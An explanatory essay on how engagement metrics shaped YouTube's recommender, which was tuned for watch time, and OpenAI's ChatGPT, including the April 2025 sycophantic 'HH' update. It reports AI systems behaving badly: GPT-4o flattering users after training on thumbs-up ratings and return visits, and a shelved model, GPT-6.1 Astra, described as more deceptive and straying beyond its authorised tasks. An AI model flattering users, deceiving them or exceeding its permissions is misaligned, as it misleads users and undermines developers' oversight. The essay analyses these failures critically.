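YouTube, which Google owns, adopted watch time to replace a worse goal, the number of views. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations there in early 2011, the company judged itself by how many videos people started. Its engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views rose quickly. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), they then noticed that someone looking for footage of a recent fight might see a picture of a punch, click on it and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would give up and try another video, but YouTube still counted the first one as a view. The bug at Bing had raised the number of searches in much the same way.

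In 2012 YouTube explained the problem to its creators, the people who upload videos, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Its software had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with "cleavage thumbnails", over videos that kept people watching. Now the software would suggest videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on whatever people watched next. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and said it also brought creators more revenue.

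### Fewer clicks, longer visits

Goodrow had proposed the change in a September 2011 email to YouTube's leaders. He needed six months to persuade them, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that retells his chapter in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). In the chapter, Goodrow illustrates the disagreement with two videos about tying a bow tie. One teaches the knot clearly in a minute. The other is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and viewers may or may not be able to tie the knot by the end. Google's search staff thought the first should obviously rank higher. Goodrow preferred the second because he saw YouTube's job as keeping people engaged.

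YouTube made the change on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20 per cent. A drop was to be expected, since the recommender had stopped promoting videos that people click on and abandon, but its size alarmed the staff. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Goodrow told Business Insider. He calmed down when the data showed that as many people as before were visiting and that watch time was rising. By May the average view lasted four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Fewer abandoned clicks would raise that average even if nobody watched any more than before, but losing a fifth of all views could raise it by only a quarter, so most of the increase must have come from longer viewing.

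Some creators lost much of their advertising income along with their views. One, who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, called to complain that he would have to go back to work. Others tried to adapt by making their videos shorter, so that people would finish them, or longer, to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both, because its software measured how much a video added to the total time of a visit.

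The creators could not make YouTube go back to views, and the company had little reason to do so, because people who watched longer saw more advertisements.

### A tenfold goal

Later in 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, YouTube's technical leader, announced to his senior colleagues a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. In Goodrow's account this was ten times the current figure, so viewing would have to grow by about 78 per cent a year. YouTube's public figure that year was over 4 billion hours a month, or more than 130 million a day, so the multiple may have been closer to seven or eight. In an interview for ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, Doerr recalled YouTube explaining that a billion hours was about a fifth of the time the world spent watching television.

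YouTube made the goal the objective of a company-wide OKR. Its key results divided the growth among search, the main app, television sets and gaming, and included the launch of a virtual-reality service. When Goodrow arrived, about 800 employees were writing hundreds of OKRs each quarter, and a team of ten might list thirty or forty objectives and complete fewer than half. Google's three-month planning cycle also suited YouTube poorly. In *Rituals for hypergrowth*, Mehrotra writes that three months was too long for a company growing so fast to commit to a plan, and too short for its ambitions. YouTube gradually settled on six-month plans and six-week sprints.

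Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, when YouTube was a third of the way to the goal. She told Doerr that people had thought the goal "would break the internet", but that such a clear objective seemed likely to energise them. She said it "gave our tech people a North Star", as quoted in *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2019 published in the Daily Herald.

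Much of the work was in very small improvements. As the deadline approached in 2016, the team made about 150 changes that each affected watch time by roughly 0.2 per cent, according to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of the same chapter. If all of them were gains and they compounded, they raised watch time by about 35 per cent (1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35). A 0.2 per cent improvement is too small to notice by watching people use the site, so a team that works this way depends on its metric to judge whether it has achieved anything.

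The team sometimes accepted a loss of watch time, but only after calculating how large it would be. In an example from Goodrow's chapter, YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks later, the decision had reduced watch time by half a per cent, as much as two or three of the small improvements had added. To its credit, the team kept to the decision, and within three months watch time in the affected group had recovered and then grown. Because the loss was temporary, the example doesn't show whether YouTube would have accepted a permanent one.

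YouTube reached a billion hours a day in October 2016, more than two months early. Goodrow announced the result the following year in *You know what's cool?*, and wrote that the hours represented people's enjoyment of the videos. Mehrotra, who had left by then, told Masters of Scale's *How to find — and keep — true North* that the goal had been specific, easy to understand and useful for making decisions. But he said it had "an obvious flaw", because nobody had established that it was good for people to watch a billion hours of YouTube a day.

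### How watch time entered the software

WBUR reported in 2019 that about 700 million of the billion daily hours came from videos that YouTube's algorithm had recommended. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system that Google's engineers had built to recommend videos. It used two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting internal values, in this case about a billion of them. The first network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. The second scored each candidate, and the viewer saw those with the highest scores.

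The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) quotes the engineers as saying they did not rank by clicks because clicks often promote deceptive videos that people do not finish. They instead used weighted logistic regression to train the second network to predict expected watch time, but acknowledged that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction".

Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of an event, meaning the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. YouTube's version works as follows:

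1. Record every impression, which is one occasion on which the site shows someone a video's title and thumbnail. Mark it as positive if the person clicked and negative if not.
2. Give each negative impression a weight of 1, and each positive impression a weight equal to the time the person spent watching. If the unit is a minute, a five-minute view counts as much as five one-minute views.
3. Train the network to produce a score *s* for each video and viewer, so that e^*s* matches the weighted odds, the total weight of the positive impressions divided by the number of negative ones.
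4. Rank the candidates by e^*s*.

The result approximates watch time. If people click on *k* of *N* impressions and watch for *T* minutes in total, the weighted odds are *T* / (*N* − *k*) and the average watch time per impression is *T* / *N*. When clicks are rare, *N* − *k* is close to *N*, so the two are nearly equal. *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) explains it another way. Weighting the clicks multiplies the ordinary odds by the average viewing time, so a video with odds of 0.04 and an average view of five minutes scores about 0.2.

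The next table applies the method to Goodrow's two bow-tie videos and to a third video with a misleading thumbnail. The figures are invented.

| | Misleading thumbnail | One-minute lesson | Ten-minute comic lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Average viewing per click | 0.1 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total viewing | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 200 minutes |
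| Ordinary odds of a click | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Odds weighted by minutes | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A program that ranked by clicks would put the misleading video first and the comic lesson last. Weighting by minutes reverses the order. The misleading video drops to the bottom, which addresses the problem that led YouTube to abandon views. But the comic lesson now scores twice as high as the short one, even though people were less than half as likely to click on it and those who did stopped watching halfway. Improving the short lesson would not close the gap, because its score would rise only to 0.11 even if every viewer watched it to the end.

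Researchers call this duration bias. Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain that people spend more time on longer videos, so watch time does not faithfully reflect their interest. Several later methods compare each view with views of videos of similar length, much as Yahoo had compared slideshow visits with each other. The weighting in YouTube's 2016 formula makes no such comparison, but it was only part of the system. According to the YouTube paper, as quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm*, the final ranking was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression, but engineers constantly adjusted it based on live A/B tests.

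At a conference in March 2017, someone asked Covington how the engineers decided what their algorithms should aim for. He answered that the product division told them which metric to increase, and they increased it. "So it's not really left up to us," he said. Many software companies divide the work this way, but here it meant that the product division, which had a number to reach by the end of 2016, chose the goal instead of the engineers, who best understood what the formula rewarded.

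### Warnings and "bad virality"

YouTube's staff used the term "bad virality" for the spread of videos that were offensive or false but broke no rules. More than twenty current and former employees told Bloomberg that leaders were unable or unwilling to act on warnings about such videos because they feared reducing engagement. One former senior manager said that staff had been "so in the weeds trying to hit our goals" that they may never have looked up.

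Before he left Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube leave up videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal reached the head of the policy team, and YouTube turned it down. In January 2019 the company adopted a very similar rule.

YouTube also nearly extended the metric to creators' pay. A plan called Project Bean would have pooled the company's income and divided it among creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if the videos carried no advertisements. The plan was meant to pay people who made sex-education and music videos that advertisers avoided, but it would also have paid the makers of outrageous videos for every extra minute watched. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it in October 2017, partly because he thought it could worsen filter bubbles, according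 to two people familiar with the discussion. A third said the plan was too complicated.

Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some had left unhappy with their employer's decisions. YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else, and said that extreme content generally did not perform well. In early 2018, an employee had tested something close to that claim by grouping "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category, which drew as much engagement as music, sport or gaming. This evidence is rough, because the employee chose which videos to include. Zunger's account is stronger evidence, because he spoke under his own name and the company later did what he had suggested. It still does not prove that the watch-time goal caused the delay.

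### Asking viewers the next day

On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Cristos Goodrow illustrated what watch time misses by recalling a time he flicked through television channels late at night and ended up watching *Under Siege 2*. If asked the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. YouTube therefore began surveying people after they watched, and trained its software to predict which videos they would give four or five stars the following day.

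YouTube says that it changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. A spokeswoman said that one part of this change came in late 2016, around the time YouTube reached its billion hours, and that by 2019 the company was receiving millions of survey responses a week. That is plenty for training a model, but it covers a very small share of the videos people watch, so the software usually has to predict how a viewer would have answered.

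*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics. One was a broader engagement metric than watch time and counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including time reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people looking at their phones, but YouTube had not settled how to define quality. The choice of metrics mattered because the company used such metrics in deciding how to pay its staff and how to build its recommender. YouTube would not say whether it had dropped plain watch time.

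Surveys are a weak guide to quality because fans answer them. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than thirty times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also organise against a video. In December 2018, huge numbers of them disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest against its policies. YouTube can learn from surveys that someone regrets an evening of action films, but it hired human reviewers to identify harmful videos that viewers enjoy, such as three hours of lies about vaccines.

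Much of the old goal survived in YouTube's later term, "valued watchtime", which *On YouTube's recommendation system* defines as time spent watching a video that the viewer considers valuable. Suppose people watch the one-minute lesson in the table for a total of 90 minutes, and viewers who rate it highly account for 90 per cent of that time. That makes 81 valued minutes. If only 40 per cent of the comic lesson's 200 minutes are valued, it still gets 80, almost as many. These figures illustrate the definition, not YouTube's ranking formula, but any measure of this kind gives a satisfied viewer more weight the longer they watch.

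Beaupré, a director at YouTube, told PPC Land that the company weights each signal differently for different people, and even for the same person at different times. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. Surveys have also led to changes that YouTube would not infer from minutes watched. For example, after viewers complained of seeing the same recommendations too often, the team tested limits on repeating them.

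### Sleep, heavy use and wellbeing

Viewers can also be satisfied with each video but regret the total hours they spent watching. YouTube's staff studied this question from at least 2018, and courts have since unsealed some of their documents. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, has published a list of them with quotations. Its selection is hostile to YouTube, but the quoted words are the employees' own.

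A February 2018 presentation on autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, concluded that it "could be potentially disrupting sleep patterns". Turning it off or limiting it at night might help people sleep more. A 2019 strategy document named three concerns that disproportionately affected people aged 13 to 24: habitual heavy use, late-night use and unintentional use. All three add to watch time, which doesn't distinguish an hour a teenager meant to spend asleep from an hour with a good mathematics teacher.

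In September 2021, someone working on autoplay and wellbeing wrote in a slide presentation: "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" The question mark suggests that the writer wasn't certain, and other teams may have been collecting something relevant. But YouTube had been logging watch time for about a decade by then, and a team responsible for wellbeing could not name a way to measure it. Without such a measure, an A/B test of a feature that reduced viewing time would have shown the lost time but not any benefit to wellbeing.

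### Goodrow's testimony

Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal in February 2026, at the Los Angeles trial where Zuckerberg had testified the week before. Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, showed Goodrow company documents in which viewer engagement was a performance priority. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he replied, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*. He said its purpose was to give people the most value, and that endless scrolling would be a failure because it would mean the recommender had not found them anything to watch.

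Goodrow's statement is very hard to accept as a description of YouTube from 2012 to 2016, when the company had a target for hours watched and its engineers trained the recommender to predict watch time. But he spoke in the present tense, and by 2026 the recommender had been using surveys for years. The public evidence does not show how much weight surveys carry relative to watch time, so his statement may be fair for the later period.

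He may also have believed it of the earlier one. He had always argued that watch time was a sign of value, and someone who believes that can spend four years increasing watch time and think he is increasing value. Lanier suggested a less flattering motive, pointing out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. But that is true of most senior executives, and it does little to explain why he preferred watch time to views.

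Lanier also showed Goodrow internal documents citing outside research on the harm of watching too much. Goodrow denied that the site was addictive. He said that his own children watched for five to six hours a day and that this was "very good" for them, according to Law360's account in ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*. He agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube, and said the company had introduced viewing timers and break reminders for that reason. The jury later found against YouTube, which said it would appeal.

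The reminders are a weaker defence than they sound. According to the 2021 presentation, people had to look for most of the wellbeing tools in the settings, and it was unclear how many did. According to an undated draft on teenagers' wellbeing, also on the Tech Oversight Project's list, YouTube did not know whether its break and bedtime reminders worked and hadn't "looked too deeply". Meanwhile, the company continued to set goals for teenagers' use. A February 2023 internal email about attracting teenagers mentioned teen-specific OKRs for "fun, engagement, and responsibility".

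## OpenAI: returning users and the training of ChatGPT

OpenAI hardly counted its users until it had a product the public wanted. It began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, and for years its staff judged their work by whether a new demonstration, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, started as another demonstration. By the spring of 2025, the company was choosing between versions of ChatGPT partly by how many users came back the next day.

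The fullest account of this change is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval. Others feared losing their jobs and stayed anonymous, and several of the most important details come only from them.

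### Why would it matter if people use it?

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after working at Dropbox and the grocery-delivery company Instacart, and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. He told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said. Colleagues asked him why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

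It was a fair question for a laboratory whose stated purpose was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, since a chatbot that writes homework may well attract more daily users than one that helps a chemist. But Turley's team needed some measure to decide which of many small changes to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important one.

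OpenAI also hired many people who had worked with such numbers before. The Information reported that about 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees had come from Meta, enough to have their own Slack channel. An internal task force surveyed staff on whether OpenAI was becoming "too much like Meta", according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*. The best known recruit is Fidji Simo, a former Facebook executive who took charge of OpenAI's consumer products in 2025. The hiring may have strengthened OpenAI's interest in growth but can't have started it, because the company had been counting returning users for two years before Simo took the job.

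### The version called HH

In early 2025 most ChatGPT users talked to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. For the April update, engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

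HH still had to go through what the company called a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to each candidate at length. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off, was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

OpenAI published its own explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which confirms the main points of the anonymous account. The A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and managers had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because users seemed to like it, and the company wrote that this "was the wrong call".

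The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' version makes the decision look worse, because it means managers overruled a specific warning about sycophancy rather than a vague concern.

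People began complaining almost immediately after the update reached everyone. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

The A/B test may have missed the problem because each tester saw only their own conversations. A user told that her business plan is brilliant has little reason to doubt it until she sees screenshots of ChatGPT telling strangers the same thing. The people who complained, OpenAI's most vocal users, may also have been harder to flatter than the average tester. If so, the test correctly showed what most people preferred, but their preference was a poor guide to quality.

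OpenAI took only days to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that had done better on its metrics, whereas YouTube took years to stop recommending borderline videos. But the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI made GG the default again because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

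OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, though Anthropic had built one in 2022. Anyone who wanted to stop HH therefore had only their impression of the model to set against a favourable metric. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

Some OpenAI employees had worried about dependence long before. In 2020 the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app for making AI friends, and OpenAI's policy staff saw how distressed users became when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

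### How a thumbs-up changes the model

HH's flattery came from post-training, the stage at which a company shapes a model's behaviour towards users, and not from an engineer's instruction. OpenAI describes the process in general terms. The model writes several responses to a message, a set of reward signals rates each one, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal strongly affects how the model behaves.

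For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a frank reply about the cereal cafe scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the signal from users, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

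| Weight on users' ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30 per cent | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 50 per cent | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight passes 37.5 per cent. An engineer could raise the weight from nothing to 30 per cent and the frank reply would still score higher, but another small change by a colleague could then put the flattering reply ahead. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone and that the combination caused the trouble.

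ChatGPT also sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. OpenAI staff called training on such choices "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal report of December 2025 that relied partly on unnamed people. OpenAI has not published its exact recipe, but the standard way to turn choices into training has three steps:

1. Collect many pairs of answers, with a record of which one the user chose.
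2. Train a separate program, called a reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. It adjusts the scores until they predict the choices, using the formula: probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).
3. Train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before.

The analyst who writes Interconnects, a newsletter on model training, thought OpenAI probably used feedback indirectly. That would fit a process in which users' feedback trains a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot.

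This procedure can magnify a slight preference. Suppose users choose the more flattering of two answers 55 per cent of the time. The formula then gives that answer a score higher by the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. In the usual mathematical version of step 3, full training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a fairly ordinary value, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4. A model that flattered people in 20 per cent of its replies before training would do so in 65 per cent afterwards. This happens even though users were close to indifferent, because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher for as long as the penalty allows.

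Such choices are "local" because each covers one answer at one moment, and the user makes it before trying the advice. YouTube, by contrast, waited until the next day to ask its viewers. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI says it trained the April update on users' ratings. According to the anonymous employees, users' return visits affected which finished version the company released. Selection is a weaker pressure than training, because managers were choosing among a handful of candidates, but its effect can build up over a year if each chosen version becomes the basis for the next update.

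There is less evidence that OpenAI trained models directly on return visits. The Information reported signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training, although OpenAI's research was supposed to be separate from the rest of the company. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the aim was to get people to log in daily instead of weekly or monthly, and staff objected to ChatGPT answering a request and then suggesting several more. Anyone can see these follow-up suggestions, but it is harder to establish why the model makes them, since a good assistant also offers to do the next step.

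### Would people go back to a flatterer?

No one has released the figures on how much HH raised the return rate. The best published evidence on the same question is an experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers first measured how much 11 leading models flatter people who ask for advice. The models' answers endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than humans' answers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had decided in every case that the writer had behaved badly, but the models' answers sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

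In the main experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the chatbot, which had different hidden instructions. One version had to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

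| Question | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving one |
| --- | --- |
| How good were the responses? | 0.46 points higher (9 per cent) |
| How likely are you to use it again for similar questions? | 0.61 points higher (13 per cent) |
| How far were you in the right? | 1.03 points higher (25 per cent) |
| How willing are you to apologise or put things right? | 0.49 points lower (10 per cent) |

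So people preferred the chatbot that left them surer of themselves and less inclined to make peace. Two more experiments, in which 1,605 people read a scenario and a reply, gave similar results. A warm, chatty style made no significant difference to how far people thought they were in the right, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the AI less than a supposed human adviser, but its flattery affected them just as much.

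The comparison probably exaggerates the commercial advantage of flattery, because hardly any company would sell a chatbot instructed to judge its customers morally unacceptable. The gap between a flattering model and a merely frank one should be smaller. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked about people's intentions after only one conversation and did not check whether anyone came back.

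The test of HH had the opposite strengths. It compared versions that OpenAI was seriously considering releasing and recorded whether people returned, but outsiders know the result only from employees' accounts. The two pieces of evidence fill each other's gaps fairly well. Flattery seems to bring people back, at least for a while, and a company that releases whichever model brings the most people back will tend to release flattering models unless something stops it.

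### The safer model and the code orange

Even before HH came out, OpenAI had reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from over 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. But it means that a rising count of active users can include people who are doing badly.

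In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. A panel of psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the campaign group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI checked a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

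When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it cut off access to GPT-4o, and many users were unhappy. People said the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. The backlash was severe enough that Altman and other executives discussed it on the record with Platformer over dinner the week after the launch.

In October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users could choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute these details to four employees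 who could see the company's Slack.

This is the clearest sign that a count had become a target. Growth of 5 per cent in about ten weeks was not especially ambitious, since ChatGPT's weekly users had gone from 500 million in April to 800 million in October, which is at least 8 per cent a month. Either the 5 per cent was on top of the growth that managers already expected, or they expected growth to slow sharply. The memo shows the head of the product treating a safer model's weaker hold on users as a business emergency. At Instagram, a similar concern had helped to delay break reminders for teenagers. The memo does not show that OpenAI undid any of its safety work to reach the goal, and neither the Times investigation nor OpenAI's public statements on ChatGPT's goals link anyone's pay to these numbers.

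On 1 December, the month after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3, Altman went further and declared a "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports, from its own unnamed sources, that a memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to the Journal's account, which the Associated Press relayed in Newsday, OpenAI was to improve speed, reliability and personalisation, and delay projects including advertising, shopping and health agents. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman also wanted staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

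The memo also called for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which takes the phrase from the Journal, reads it as a decision to raise engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. That reading goes beyond the quoted words, since user signals include complaints about wrong answers, and by December OpenAI had promised the sycophancy tests that it lacked in April. But Altman was asking, in a hurry, for more use of the kind of signals that had made HH sycophantic eight months earlier.

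OpenAI missed its largest user goal, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported this in April 2026 from unnamed sources, along with several missed sales targets and trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) that month put ChatGPT at 900 million weekly users, so it had gained only about 100 million in the six months after October 2025, compared with 300 million in the six months before. Growth then recovered, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference in September 2026.

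By then the billion may have mattered less to OpenAI. CTech's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* cites another Journal report, which describes a plan to shift attention from consumers to coding tools and business customers, where Anthropic was doing well.

### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI has some good arguments for rejecting the comparison with social media. It calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company wrote that it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

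Bing's experimenters took almost the same position in 2012, when they chose to judge changes by sessions per user instead of total queries. For someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, return visits are about as good a proxy for usefulness as anyone has found. She can switch to Gemini or Claude in a minute, so if she keeps coming back, the tool probably works.

OpenAI also has less to gain from long sessions than Facebook or YouTube had. Every reply uses computing power, and most users pay nothing. Advisor Perspectives called the consumer business an enormous computing cost. A long session with a free user loses the company money unless the user later subscribes or sees advertisements.

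According to the employees, HH did better than its rivals on return visits, the measure OpenAI had chosen to show usefulness. But that measure doesn't distinguish someone who returns for help with a spreadsheet from someone who returns each night to be told he was right about his ex-wife. Bing had less of this problem because few people return to a search engine for approval. OpenAI partly acknowledged the problem in the same statement, saying it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it has not published one.

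OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the version current during the code orange (OpenAI, 2025), the goal was models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. The Spec had discouraged sycophancy since before HH, which shows that a written principle can have little effect when no launch test enforces it.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

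The new Model Spec addresses the weakness of one-click feedback more directly than the old one. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It asks the model to consider how users might feel after more thought, such as whether they would regret sending an angry email. The model may raise the point but must not treat its guess about what users want as their decision. That would rule out both HH's flattery and the opposite fault, paternalism. Mowshowitz thought the new Spec was much like the old one in practice, and regretted that OpenAI had cut back its sections on loving humanity and being curious.

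The Spec covers what a model should do but not how managers choose between models. OpenAI could train two versions on the same principles and still release the one with more daily users. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully live up to the updated Spec.

A launch that OpenAI cancelled is better evidence of its priorities. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In April 2025 OpenAI had let favourable user data outweigh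 its testers' doubts, but this time it gave up a release that customers and investors were waiting for. The cases differ, however, because a model that deceives people and oversteps its instructions annoys customers as well as safety staff. The decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model whose main fault was that people liked it too much.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman used to dislike the idea of advertising. In 2024 he described a chatbot that tells people what to buy as a dystopian vision, and said he liked knowing that he was a paying customer and not the product. In June 2025 he said that letting advertisers change ChatGPT's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment". The Decoder reports that by that autumn OpenAI was considering ads based on ChatGPT's memory, which stores details such as where a user lives and the names of relatives.

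OpenAI announced plans for advertisements in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar argued that people come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy and where to go, and that relevant options help them as long as they are "clearly labeled and genuinely useful". Advertising also helps pay for the free service, which most users could not or would not otherwise buy.

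OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would be visibly separate from them, and that it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. It also said it would not advertise to people under 18 or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and repeated that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

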